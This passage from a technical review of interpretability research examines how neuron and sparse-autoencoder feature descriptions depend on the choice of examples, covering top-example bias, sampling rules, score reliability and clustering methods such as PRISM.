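Testing tokens one at a time can miss responses that depend on context. Another unit didn't respond to any single token, but 39 tokens activated it when they followed "Despite", as in "Despite soundness". Isolated tokens and two-word fragments are also unlike ordinary text, so these tests are better for discovering a possible meaning than for measuring how common that meaning is. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) notes that the choice of corpus even determines which features researchers can score.

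### How much of a neuron's effect comes from its top images

Even within a single corpus, the inputs below the top examples may matter to the network. Oikarinen and Weng measured how much, using ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2016, and 50,000 test images. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how the network's output changed on each image. The impact of neuron $k$ on image $x$ is

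$$I_k(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Delta \mathrm{Acc}_k(x) - \Delta L_k(x)\big).$$

The accuracy term $\Delta \mathrm{Acc}_k$ is a score for the image divided by the number of images the full network classifies correctly. The score is 1 if the network classifies the image correctly only with the neuron, −1 if only without it, and 0 otherwise. The loss term $\Delta L_k$ is the loss with the neuron minus the loss without it, divided by the full network's total loss. Impact is positive when the neuron helps.

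*Top Impact* is the share of a neuron's total effect that comes from the fraction $\beta$ of images with the highest activations:

$$TI_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta N} |I_k(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |I_k(x_{(i)})|},$$

where $N$ is the number of images and $x_{(i)}$ is the image with the $i$-th highest activation. If every image mattered equally, Top Impact would equal $\beta$.

Averaged over all the neurons, the top 15 images account for 0.258% of the effect, the top 2% for about 10%, and the top half for about 77%. The table splits the images into separate bands.

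| Images, ranked by activation | Share of the neuron's effect | Effect per image, relative to the average image |
|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | 0.3% | 8.6 |
| 16–100 | 1.3% | 7.4 |
| 101–1,000 | 8.7% | 4.8 |
| 1,001–5,000 | 21.2% | 2.7 |
| 5,001–25,000 | 46.0% | 1.2 |
| 25,001–50,000 | 22.5% | 0.5 |

Strong activations do matter more, as defenders of top examples argue, since a top-15 image has almost nine times the effect of an average one. But there are only 15 of these images, the same number used by MILAN, an established method for describing neurons. The ratio also depends on depth, and is less than two in the first layer and about 11 in the last block of layers.

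These figures don't show that the other images have a different meaning. Suppose a neuron's effect on an image is proportional to its activation, and activations follow an exponential distribution, in which higher values become steadily rarer. The top fraction $q$ of images then carries a share

$$q\,(1 - \ln q)$$

of the total effect. This gives 0.27% for the top 15 images, 9.8% for the top 2% and 33% for the top 10%, very close to the measured 0.26%, 10.2% and 31.4%. (For the top half it gives 85%, which is somewhat too high.) The agreement may be partly luck, because the measurements are averages over very different layers. Still, a neuron that responded to just one concept, strongly in some images and weakly in many more, could produce much the same numbers.

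Two choices in the measurement probably make top images look less important than they are. The formula adds up absolute values, so small accidental changes accumulate even when they help on one image and hurt on the next. Setting a neuron to zero also removes its usual background activation, which affects ordinary images too. Replacing each activation with the neuron's average would avoid this. But correcting either choice seems unlikely to raise the share for 15 images from a quarter of a percent to close to a majority.

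### Snow at the top, dogs lower down

Someone has to look at the images to learn whether the meaning changes. Oikarinen and Weng divided the range from zero to a neuron's highest activation into eight equal intervals and plotted which kinds of image fell into each. Neuron 136, in the last block of ResNet-50, responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dogs and similar animals at lower ones. The earlier methods they tested described only the snow. This is the same problem as in the example of legal text and recipes, but in a real network. Neuron 140 changes less, since the kind of bird varies with the level of activation but nearly all the images show birds.

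Their solution is to describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. The predicted activation for an image $x$ is

$$s(x) = \sum_i w_i\, P(c_i \mid x),$$

where $P(c_i \mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ is present and $w_i$ is its weight. The description of neuron 136 starts with 2.78 × snowmobile, 2.60 × ski and 1.97 × sled. Another neuron in the same block has a description that includes coral reefs, fish and digital clocks.

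The probabilities come either from existing labels or from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a phrase matches an image. A program fits the weights using images from the whole range of activations. It adds concepts one at a time, up to ten, and stops when another would raise the correlation with the true activations by less than 0.02. For ResNet-50, the average description has between four and five concepts.

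On 10,000 new images, activations predicted from descriptions built with SigLIP had an average correlation of 0.38 with the true activations, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. Some of this advantage came from using a related SigLIP model to make the predictions, but with a different model the correlations were still 0.30 and 0.17. The new descriptions also contain more concepts, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from covering lower activations. The extra concepts can't explain all of the gain, because in ViT-B/16 the new descriptions have fewer than two concepts on average and the correlation still rose from 0.17 to 0.35.

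A stricter test replaces the neuron's activations with those predicted from its description and checks whether the network gives the same output. A perfect description would score 1, and always predicting the neuron's average would score 0. The new descriptions averaged 0.07, compared with 0.02 for the best earlier method, so even a description of the whole activation range leaves most of a typical neuron's effect unexplained. Oikarinen and Weng think this is largely because many neurons have no simple description, though they also blame imperfect descriptions and predictions.

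### Do sparse features behave the same way?

The percentages for ResNet-50 don't apply directly to SAE units. Setting an SAE unit to zero changes nothing on the many inputs where it is already zero. Its entire effect comes from the contexts where it activates, so the relevant question is how that effect is divided among them.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which describes Anthropic's 2024 work on SAE units in the model Claude 3 Sonnet, makes the same case as Bricken and colleagues for concentrating on strong activations. Weak activations are often somewhat related to the main concept too. For example, a unit for transit infrastructure is weakly active on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use. Rounding very weak activations down to zero can make units more specific without much harm to the SAE's reconstruction of the model's internal state, which is good evidence that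 the weakest activations matter little.

It leaves open what happens in the middle of the distribution. If the exponential model above held for a unit with 10,000 activating contexts, nearly all of the unit's effect would lie outside the top 20 examples. Those 20 would carry 1.4% of the effect, or about 5% if the effect grew with the square of the activation. In the squared case, the top decile would carry about 60%.

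Some evidence also suggests that descriptions of SAE units miss weaker activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports an average precision of 0.85 but a recall of 0.64 for descriptions of units in Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers attribute the low recall to the use of top examples, which tend to come from one language or a few, while the test also included weaker activations. Scorer errors could also explain part of the low recall. A unit with unrelated meanings at different activation levels, like neuron 136, would be a more serious problem than one whose top examples are in a single language, but readers can't distinguish the two from an average recall figure.

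### Texts that should activate a feature but don't

Activating contexts never show where a feature is off. Someone who sees a feature activate on harmful requests might therefore assume that it detects harmful requests in general, when it misses most of them.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested how often an SAE unit activates on new texts that resemble its known activating texts. They gave a language model 15 short activating texts, ten of them top examples and five sampled with a preference for strong activations. The model wrote ten new texts with the same properties, and the researchers called the fraction that activated the unit its *sensitivity*. This is a form of precision that uses examples in place of a written description. In early trials, including a description made the new texts less likely to activate the unit, apparently because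 it was often too general, so the researchers left it out.

In a study of an SAE with about a million units, trained on Gemma 2 2B, most of the units tested did well. But among 1,347 units whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 in a standard automated test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or lower, including 23 at 0.2 or lower. Eight units had description scores above 0.9 and a sensitivity of zero. Across all tested units, the correlation between sensitivity and description score was only 0.24.

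In most cases where a generated text failed to activate the unit, the language model does not appear to have misunderstood the examples. Annotators compared texts with a unit's activating examples without knowing where the texts came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the unit as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. Only one of the 62 failed texts seemed unrelated.

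The results for the eight units with zero sensitivity are less certain. For three of them, Tian and colleagues warn that the result may be an artefact, because the generated passages began with the words that should have activated the unit. A unit may need some preceding text, and failures were more common when there was little of it. The scores are also rough, because each is based on only ten texts. Even if those texts were independent, ten failures would only rule out a true sensitivity above about 26%. The 82 units at or below 0.5 are better evidence of a general problem than the eight at zero.

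One known cause is *absorption*, in which a specific unit activates in place of a general one on some inputs. A unit for mathematics might stay off in a passage about algebra because a unit for algebra is on instead. The unit for Arabic script that stays off for some instances of "al-" looks like a similar case. Absorption could also help explain why wider SAEs, which have more room for specific units, had lower average sensitivity. It was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 units, but between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million.

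These averages describe only some of the units. The researchers excluded units that had fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, and units that no longer activated on more than a tenth of their shortened examples. This left 2,061 of the 10,000 units they sampled from the million-unit SAE for the main analysis. The excluded units may be less reliable, or they may need longer passages to activate.

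### The least activating inputs

For some features, the bottom of the ranking is informative too. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) studied both ends of the ranking for neurons in macaque monkeys' V1, the first cortical area for vision, and V4, an intermediate one. They ranked 1.2 million images for each neuron using "digital twins", artificial networks that predict how each recorded neuron would respond to a given image. They then took the 15 most activating images and, where the neuron had enough background activity, the 15 least activating.

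A language model described what the images at each end had in common, and an image generator made new pictures from the descriptions. The researchers then rotated, resized and shifted the pictures to suit the neuron. A description passed if the neuron's best picture reached the most extreme 5% of its predicted responses to natural images. As a control, they adjusted random images in the same way.

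| Brain area and target | Neurons | Passed with pictures from the description | Passed with random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, highest 5% of responses | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, lowest 5% of responses | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, highest 5% of responses | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, lowest 5% of responses | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% |

For V4 neurons, words can describe what suppresses a neuron as well as what excites it. They work less well for V1 neurons, perhaps because there are many ways to suppress one, or because precise angles and spacings are hard to put into words. A description passes the test if it identifies one thing that drives the neuron to an extreme, even if other things do too, so "legal text" would also pass. Lad and colleagues ran the test on the digital twins, not on live animals.

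*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Karantzas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from animals and found that the least activating images of many neurons resemble each other about as much as the most activating ones do. These neurons have a fairly high background firing rate, so an image can lower it. The image with the lowest predicted response tended to bring recorded activity below this background level. In V4, an image's similarity to the two extremes explained an average of 23% of the variation in these neurons' predicted responses, so both extremes are informative but leave most of the variation unexplained.

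The results were different for sparse neurons, which respond strongly to a few images and stay near their background level for the rest. The predicted least activating image could fall almost anywhere in the recorded ranking, and replacing the least activating images with random ones did not change how well the researchers could predict the neuron's responses.

The low end of an artificial feature is worth checking if the feature can go well below its usual value. BERT's neurons are candidates, since they mostly range from −1 to 1. An SAE unit is more like a sparse neuron. Almost every input is tied at zero, so the "15 least activating" passages would be an arbitrary selection.

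## Experiments on which examples the explaining model sees

Descriptions may miss weaker activations because the explainer sees only strong ones, so researchers have tried several other ways of choosing its examples. The average gains are smaller than one might expect from the arguments against top examples, and for some features a wider range of examples makes the description worse.

### Rules for choosing examples

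When the explainer has room for $k$ examples, the *top-k* rule selects the $k$ contexts with the highest activations. These usually show a clear pattern, but the rule favours whichever meaning activates the feature most strongly and leaves out any meaning that appears only at lower activations.

*Uniform sampling* picks $k$ activating contexts at random with equal probability. Common meanings dominate the sample, and rare ones may not appear. Most of the examples also activate the feature only weakly. If a feature has 10,000 activating contexts and its activations follow an exponential distribution, half of the contexts have activations below about 7% of the maximum.

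*Stratified sampling* picks the same number of contexts from each decile, so a set of 40 examples would have four from each. On average, the mix of examples is the same as in uniform sampling. Stratifying only prevents unlucky samples, such as one with nothing from the top decile. It can still miss rare meanings, and most of its examples are as weak as those from uniform sampling.

*Diversity-seeking selection* starts with one example, often the strongest. It then finds how far each remaining candidate is from the nearest example already chosen, adds the candidate for which this distance is greatest, and repeats:

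$$x_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{x}\; \min_{s \in S}\; d(x, s),$$

where $S$ is the set of examples chosen so far and $d$ is a distance between texts. One such distance uses word overlap. If $W_x$ is the set of content words in text $x$, then

$$d(x,s) = 1 - \frac{|W_x \cap W_s|}{|W_x \cup W_s|}.$$

Another uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the texts. This rule favours unusual contexts, so it can find a rare meaning early, but it also tends to pick garbled text and accidental activations. The resulting set doesn't show how common each meaning is. Distance also doesn't always match difference in meaning. A recipe for onion soup and a recipe for sponge cake may share no content words, and word overlap would then place them as far apart as a recipe and a lease.

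*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines rules, giving the explainer up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the nonzero activations. The table applies this rule and the first three to the invented feature for legal text and recipes, where 10% of the activating contexts are legal text.

| Rule | Legal contexts, on average | Recipes, on average | Chance of missing one kind entirely |
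|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| 20 at random | 2 | 18 | 12% |
| Two from each decile | 2 | 18 | 2% |
| Top ten, plus five from each quarter | 12 | 18 | 0% |

The mixed rule is the safest here, although an explainer that treated the sample as representative would estimate that 40% of the activating contexts were legal. The table omits diversity-seeking selection because its results would depend on how the texts were worded.

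### Top examples against the whole distribution

Paulo and colleagues compared the first three rules on more than 500 units of a 131,000-unit SAE trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B was both explainer and scorer. For each unit and each rule, the explainer saw 40 examples and wrote one description. The researchers then tested the description on 100 activating contexts, ten from each decile, and 100 non-activating ones. Because the activating test contexts represent the whole distribution, a description that fits only the strongest ones scores lower.

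The table gives the median scores. Under each rule, the middle half of the units spanned about 0.2 on every score, so scores varied far more between units than between rules. For the embedding score, a small model embeds the description and the contexts, and the score is the chance that a random activating context lies closer to the description than a random non-activating one.

| Examples shown | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
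|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from each quantile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| None (random description) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Random and stratified samples gave almost the same results, as expected, since both rules produce the same average mix of examples. Top examples did slightly worse on fuzzing and detection. The difference in detection was 0.02, or four of the 200 test contexts. Top examples provided about 90% of the improvement that wider samples did over a random description, which scored 0.51.

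With about 500 units, each median has a standard error of roughly 0.01, so the fuzzing difference of 0.03 to 0.04 is probably real, while the detection difference is less certain. Comparing the rules unit by unit would be more precise than comparing medians. The embedding score ranks top examples highest, but this is weak evidence for them because the score agrees with human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.32) much less than fuzzing does.

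The overall scores are close partly because two differences offset each other. Descriptions from top examples were better at rejecting non-activating contexts but worse at recognising activating ones. Their accuracy dropped sharply in the lowest deciles, where the other descriptions had a smaller drop. With equal numbers of both kinds of context, detection accuracy is the average of the rejection rate and recall. A description that rejects five percentage points more of the non-activating contexts but scores 0.02 lower overall must therefore have recall nine points lower.

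That equal weighting can also overstate how well a broad description would work in practice. If a feature is active in 1,000 of a million contexts, a description with ten points more recall finds another 100 of them. If its false-alarm rate is also five points higher, it adds nearly 50,000 false alarms, yet its balanced score would still be 0.025 higher. Balanced scores are therefore a poor basis for choosing between two descriptions when one has better recall and the other produces fewer false alarms.

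### One feature that gains and one that loses

The choice of examples can matter far more for individual features than the medians suggest. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature whose top examples led to a description about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect other things. Examples from the whole distribution added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, which raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93 and the fuzzing score from 0.80 to 0.95. The second description suggests that the feature may respond largely to the letters "buff" rather than to the concept of a buffer.

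Another unit responds to descriptions of food, often with mentions of leftovers. The explainer described this pattern correctly when given the top examples, and its description scored 0.89 on both detection and fuzzing. When given a random sample, it gave a vague description of tokens near "prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession or quantity", which scored 0.54 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing, barely better than chance.

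The second failure is easy to understand if most of the 40 examples were weak. Under the prompt's instructions, the explainer needn't mention uninformative examples, but it can't identify them until it has found the pattern. The activation values beside each example show which ones are strong, but removing these values in a separate test lowered the median fuzzing and detection scores by only 0.01.

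Using more examples helps up to a point. The median detection score was 0.71 with ten examples, 0.72 with 20, 0.74 with 40 and 0.73 with 60. Going from ten to 40 made slightly more difference than replacing top examples with random ones. The gains may stop partly because the explainer must still fit everything into one short description. A more capable explainer didn't help much either. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 0.75 and human writers 0.74, although the human descriptions covered only 100 features.

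A researcher could write a description from each kind of sample and keep whichever scores better. Detection scoring costs nearly 30 times as much as writing the descriptions, so most of the added expense would come from testing the extra ones. The scores are also noisy. An accuracy of 0.74 on 200 contexts has a standard error of about 0.03, which is small enough to separate the two food descriptions but too large to separate many closer pairs. The chosen description also needs to be tested on new contexts, because chance tends to inflate the winning score in a noisy comparison.

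### Choosing varied examples from a narrow pool

In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tested diversity-seeking selection on text that a language model had written to activate a feature. They trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to take a direction in the original model's internal state and write text that aligns with it. During training, the original model read each text, and the copy received a higher reward the more closely the internal state at the best-matching token pointed in the requested direction. The method is called activation inversion because it goes from an activation back to text.

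The generated texts often activate a unit more strongly than its top examples do. For 512 units of an SAE on this model, the best of eight texts activated the unit 89% of the time, and 31% of the time it produced a higher activation than any found in 10 million tokens of ordinary text.

The researchers then generated 64 texts for each unit and gave the explainer 16 of them. These were either the 16 that activated the unit most strongly, 16 chosen for variety as measured by word overlap, or 16 chosen for variety in the model's internal state. For comparison, the explainer also described each unit from the 16 strongest passages in the corpus, with at most one per document. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote all the descriptions and scored them on 20 activating and 20 non-activating passages from a separate corpus. Half the non-activating passages were near misses that excited the unit slightly, but too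 little to count as active.

| Examples shown | Features scored | Detection | Activating passages accepted | Non-activating passages rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 strongest corpus passages | 506 | 0.810 | 71% | 91% |
| 16 strongest generated texts | 456 | 0.680 | 38% | 99% |
| 16 generated texts, varied by word overlap | 444 | 0.694 | 40% | 98% |
| 16 generated texts, varied by internal state | 449 | 0.690 | 40% | 98% |

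Nearly all the loss was in recall. The descriptions from generated texts were too specific, so they rarely caused false alarms but missed most of the passages that activated the unit. Choosing varied texts recovered only two to three of the 33 points of missing recall.

For one unit, for example, the strongest generated texts were all versions of one sentence about an analysis that identified many known compounds. The explainer therefore described a template about analyses that uncover known and novel compounds, which scored 0.62 on detection. The corpus passages came from papers about epilepsy genes, a cancer drug and other subjects. With these, the explainer described verbs of scientific discovery in general, which scored 0.88. The researchers picked this case from the 36 in which the corpus passages led to much higher scores. They also give a case that favours the generated texts, a unit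 for "perpetuate", where the description based on those texts scored 0.88 and the one based on corpus passages scored 0.72.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues suggest that all 64 texts for a feature may show a single facet of it. If so, any 16 of them would cover less of the feature than 16 passages from different documents would. Their training method makes this plausible because it rewards the single best-aligned text and does not reward variety. On another set of features, they estimated that a group of eight generated texts effectively contained 2.2 distinct texts, compared with 2.9 for eight corpus passages. These estimates fit the hypothesis but don't test it, because varied wording could still express the same facet and the selection experiment drew only from the same 64 texts.

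It is hard to tell whether choosing varied texts helped. The increases of 0.014 and 0.010 compare averages over different sets of features, because the explainer refused to describe some features, and refused more often when the examples were generated. Most of the refusals concerned rare features. When the researchers counted each refusal as a score of 0.5, so that every average covered all 512 features, the increases shrank to 0.008 and 0.007. For comparison, the score for the corpus descriptions fell from 0.810 to 0.797 on a second set of test passages, partly because some rare features dropped out. The researchers scored the descriptions from all three groups of generated texts on the same test passages, so a paired comparison could have detected a small real gain, but they didn't compute one.

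The much larger gap between generated texts and corpus passages is unlikely to be due to chance. On the 453 features scored under both conditions, it was 0.132, with a 95% interval from 0.123 to 0.143. Some of the gap may come from the design of the experiment. All the test passages were corpus text, which favours descriptions written from corpus text, and the corpus passages gave the explainer nearly twice as much to read.

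The best-performing condition also used top examples, but they came from 16 documents, which seems to have given the explainer more useful variety than any choice among the generated texts. Descriptions based on these examples still identified only 37% of the test passages with the weakest activations. The overall recall of 71% is probably too high, because the researchers drew the activating test passages from four equal ranges of activation, which gives strong activations more weight than they have in ordinary text.

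A selection rule can't recover a meaning that is missing from the pool it selects from. In the invented feature, the top 800 contexts are all legal, so the 16 most varied of the top 64 would be leases, judgments and statutes, with no recipes to reveal the second meaning. Variety within such a pool could still correct a description of the dominant meaning that is too narrow, such as "leases" where "legal text" would be right.

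The rule is more likely to help when the pool is wide. A researcher could draw 299 activating contexts at random, which gives a 95% chance of including at least one example of a meaning that accounts for 1% of them, and then choose 16 varied ones. The results could be compared with those from 16 contexts chosen at random from the same pool. De Schamphelaere and colleagues didn't run this test, so their small gains aren't evidence against using the rule with a wide pool. A related idea is to cluster the pool before choosing.

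### How much a score changes from draw to draw

All these comparisons assume that a description's score reflects something stable about the feature. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* tests this assumption by repeating the whole procedure with different examples, using SAEs on the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. For each feature, it makes five draws of ten examples from the 100 sequences that activated the feature most. Each draw produces its own description and scores.

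The researchers computed simulation, detection, fuzzing and *purity* scores. For purity, the scorer judges which texts match the description, and the score is high if those texts activate the feature most strongly.

Their main measure of reliability is the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between features}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within features}}}.$$

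If three features score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 respectively in every draw, the ICC is 1. If the same three scores are assigned to the features at random in each draw, the ICC is about 0, even though the average score in each draw is still 0.6. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when one feature's scores differ from each other as much as the scores of different features do. By convention, an ICC below 0.5 is poor.

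The table gives the ICC when the researchers changed one part of the procedure at a time. In each cell, the first number is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

| Score | New draw | New corpus | New explainer | Reworded description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.86 / 0.93 |
| Detection | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.82 / 0.93 |
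| Fuzzing | 0.35 / 0.16 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.24 / 0.27 |
| Purity | −0.01 / −0.08 | 0.12 / 0.11 | 0.48 / 0.29 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Simulation and purity scores from one draw barely predict which features will have better descriptions in another. The ten features with the highest simulation scores in each of two draws overlapped no more than random lists would. With 239 features on Pythia, two random lists of ten share an average of 0.4 features. By contrast, when the descriptions were reworded, about nine of the ten features with the highest detection scores stayed in the top ten.

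Something other than ordinary sampling error also seems to affect the scores. The average simulation score on Pythia was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 in the five draws. With this many features, chance should move the average by only about 0.02. On Apertus the averages were 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13, so the draws ranked in the same order. Purity in the two models also rose and fell together across the draws. Perhaps each draw used the same random seed for every feature, and so took examples from the same places in the ranking, but that is a guess.

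This matters because the ICC for draws counts a shift that affects every feature as variation within features. A rough correction using the published averages and standard deviations raises the ICC for simulation to about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus. For purity, it gives about 0.12 and 0.01. The shared shifts can explain the negative values, but the scores remain very unreliable after the correction.

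Most of the remaining noise probably comes from the test texts. For one Pythia feature, all five descriptions were about algebraic equations, in nearly the same words, yet the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The researchers conclude that changes in the description can't explain this range. They describe the score as token by token, but in their printed prompt they ask the scorer for one number per text. If the correlation is computed from one number for each of a few texts, large swings are to be expected.

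The average detection score hardly changed, staying between 0.61 and 0.63 on Pythia. But features differed little from each other in score, and a test with ten activating and ten non-activating texts is too coarse to rank them, so a low ICC here doesn't mean that the scores vary widely.

Much of the noise from this instability cancels out in Paulo and colleagues' comparison, because they averaged over hundreds of features and used 200 test contexts for each. The instability matters far more when someone compares two descriptions of one feature on a handful of texts. Every draw in the reliability study came from the top 100 sequences, so the study can't show whether wider samples would make descriptions more or less stable.

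### When a new corpus changes the score

When a feature's score changes with the corpus, the score may be unreliable or the feature may be specialised. The researchers compared four corpora: the Pile (the mixed collection used to train the SAEs), C4 (web text), Wikipedia, and GitHub code. A feature for programming comments should behave differently on Wikipedia, so a low ICC for that feature would not indicate a fault in the method.

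They argue that specialisation can't be the whole explanation, because scores were unstable even between the Pile and C4, which both consist of general text. Average scores also differed about as much between similar corpora as between dissimilar ones. To show the instability between the Pile and C4, they cite an overlap between the top-ten lists of 0.68 times chance on both models. In their full results, however, 0.68 is the average over all pairs of corpora on Pythia, and the average for Apertus is 0.97. The case for noise is plausible, but the 0.68 figure isn't specific to the Pile and C4.

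Taking two separate samples from each corpus would give a clearer answer. If a feature's score differs as much between two samples of the Pile as between the Pile and GitHub, the corpus has no visible effect. If the score differs only between corpora, and does so again with new samples, that is much better evidence of specialisation.

Researchers also need to compare the descriptions across corpora, because a feature's apparent meaning can change while its score stays steady. One Pythia feature looked like a detector of bacteria and infections on the Pile and of computer viruses on GitHub, with simulation scores of 0.87 and 0.79. A single idea of infection could cover both. The descriptions of one Apertus feature are harder to reconcile. They were about headings on the Pile, physical properties on C4, the attribution of statements on Wikipedia and assembly language on GitHub, all with simulation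 scores between 0.68 and 0.82. This resembles the BERT neurons whose top sentences formed a different coherent pattern in each corpus.

An automatic measure of similarity between descriptions wouldn't reliably detect it either. Another Apertus feature had descriptions about titles, the ends of phrases, the passive voice and assembly language, yet their average similarity was 0.81 on a scale where identical texts score 1. If unrelated descriptions can score that high, the average of 0.82 across corpora on Apertus is weak evidence that descriptions agree, although the researchers treat values in this range as high. Someone has to read the descriptions side by side to check whether they agree.

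The researchers don't claim that their results extend to every setup. They used one scorer, Gemini Flash, and one layer of each model, with between 100 and 267 features per condition. Gemini Flash also wrote the reworded descriptions in the main experiment, which may have made scores look more stable under rewording than they are. When GPT-4o mini did the rewording on Pythia, the ICC for purity fell from 0.65 to 0.46. The estimates of how much each choice contributes to the variation are approximate. For simulation scores on Pythia, the share due to the draw is 59% in the paper's text but 50% in its table. Both figures are far above the share due to the type of SAE, which is below 7%.

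## Experiments that group a feature's examples by meaning or cause

Choosing better examples has limited benefit if the explainer still has to fit them all into one short description. Several teams have therefore sorted a feature's examples into groups and described each group separately.

The idea of grouping a feature's examples comes from work on image models. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune pointed out in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), and again in a 2019 survey, that the nine images that activate a unit most may show only one of the things it responds to. A unit for grocery stores, for example, has to respond both to shopfronts and to rows of vegetables. The researchers grouped the images by similarity and generated a separate picture for each group.

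### Grouping texts by meaning

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, do something similar for language models. Their method, PRISM, has three steps:

1. Run excerpts of 512 tokens from a web corpus through the model and average the feature's activation over each excerpt. Take 1,000 excerpts, evenly spaced by rank within the top 1%.
2. Turn each excerpt into an embedding with a separate text model, and divide the embeddings into five groups with an algorithm called k-means.
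3. For each group, show Gemini 1.5 Pro the 20 excerpts with the highest average activations, with the most active tokens marked, and ask for a description.

K-means places five centres among the embeddings, assigns each excerpt to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its excerpts. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. It always returns five groups, however many meanings the feature has. To see whether the groups differ, the researchers embed the five descriptions and average the similarity of all ten pairs. They call the result a polysemanticity score, although a *low* score indicates a polysemantic feature.

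OpenAI had listed one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly monosemantic. PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. A neuron that responded only to "a" and "an" might produce all three, since "a week" appears in texts about time periods and "a great time" in texts about personal experiences, so the varied descriptions are not clear evidence of polysemanticity. Each embedding represents a whole excerpt and carries no information about which tokens activated the neuron, so two excerpts can land in different groups for reasons unrelated to the neuron.

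### Five chances against one

To score a description, Kopf and colleagues have Gemini write ten texts that fit it and compare them with 1,000 random texts. Their AUC is the chance that a random text written from the description activates the feature more, on average over its tokens, than a random control text, so guessing gives 0.5. (The formula in the main text is backwards under the labels used there. The appendix swaps the labels, which corrects it.)

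Each row of the table gives average AUCs for about 60 features. The single descriptions for GPT-2 XL come from OpenAI's method, and the rest come from a method that also uses a feature's effect on the model's output.

| Features | PRISM, best of five | PRISM, average of five | Single description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
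| GPT-2 Small SAE units | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma SAE units | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The main comparison is uneven because the 0.85 is the best of five attempts, while the 0.64 comes from only one. AUCs are also noisy with only ten texts per description. Even if all five descriptions were unrelated to the neuron and their texts behaved like random ones, the highest of the five AUCs would average about 0.61.

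A control experiment in the same paper shows a larger effect. The researchers gave GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions written for other neurons. The best of five wrong descriptions scored 0.65, about the same as the 0.64 for OpenAI's single description of the right neuron. PRISM's best of five scored much higher, at 0.85, so its best descriptions do capture something. But PRISM's five descriptions average 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's one, and the four other than the best average only 0.60. A fairer test would give OpenAI's method five attempts as well, or choose PRISM's best description on one set of generated texts and score it on another.

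AUC tests whether texts that fit a description activate the feature, which is closer to precision than to recall, so even a fair AUC wouldn't measure how much of the feature's activity the descriptions cover. A neuron with ten meanings would get a perfect best-of-five score even if PRISM found only one of them. Kopf and colleagues don't report what share of the activating excerpts fits at least one of the five descriptions. That share would show whether grouping recovers meanings that a single description misses.

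They take the lower scores for SAE units as evidence that neurons are easier to interpret reliably. The gap may partly be an artefact of the formula, which gives no credit for ties. If an SAE unit is zero on many texts in both groups, its AUC can fall below 0.5 even when the description is reasonable.

### What the top 1% contains

The share of a feature's activating contexts that falls in the top 1% of excerpts depends on how often the feature is active. The invented feature for legal text and recipes is active in exactly 1% of its corpus, so PRISM's sample would span the whole activation distribution, with about 100 legal texts and 900 recipes. If the feature were active in 20% of a corpus, with the same mix, the top 1% would be the strongest twentieth of its activating contexts, all of them legal texts. The limit therefore matters most for neurons, which tend to be active much more often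 than SAE units.

Kopf and colleagues also ran PRISM on each quarter of the activation range in GPT-2 XL. The top quarter gave a best-of-five AUC of 0.85, the same as the top 1%. The lower three quarters gave between 0.69 and 0.74, which the researchers interpreted as a link between strong activation and good descriptions. But on this test, even accurate descriptions of weaker activations get low scores. Texts between the 50th and 75th percentiles activate the neuron more strongly than about 62% of random texts do, on average, so a perfect description of them would have an AUC of only about 0.62.

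Within each group, the explainer again receives only the 20 strongest excerpts, which recreates the problem of top examples on a smaller scale. Drawing examples from every decile of the group would avoid this.

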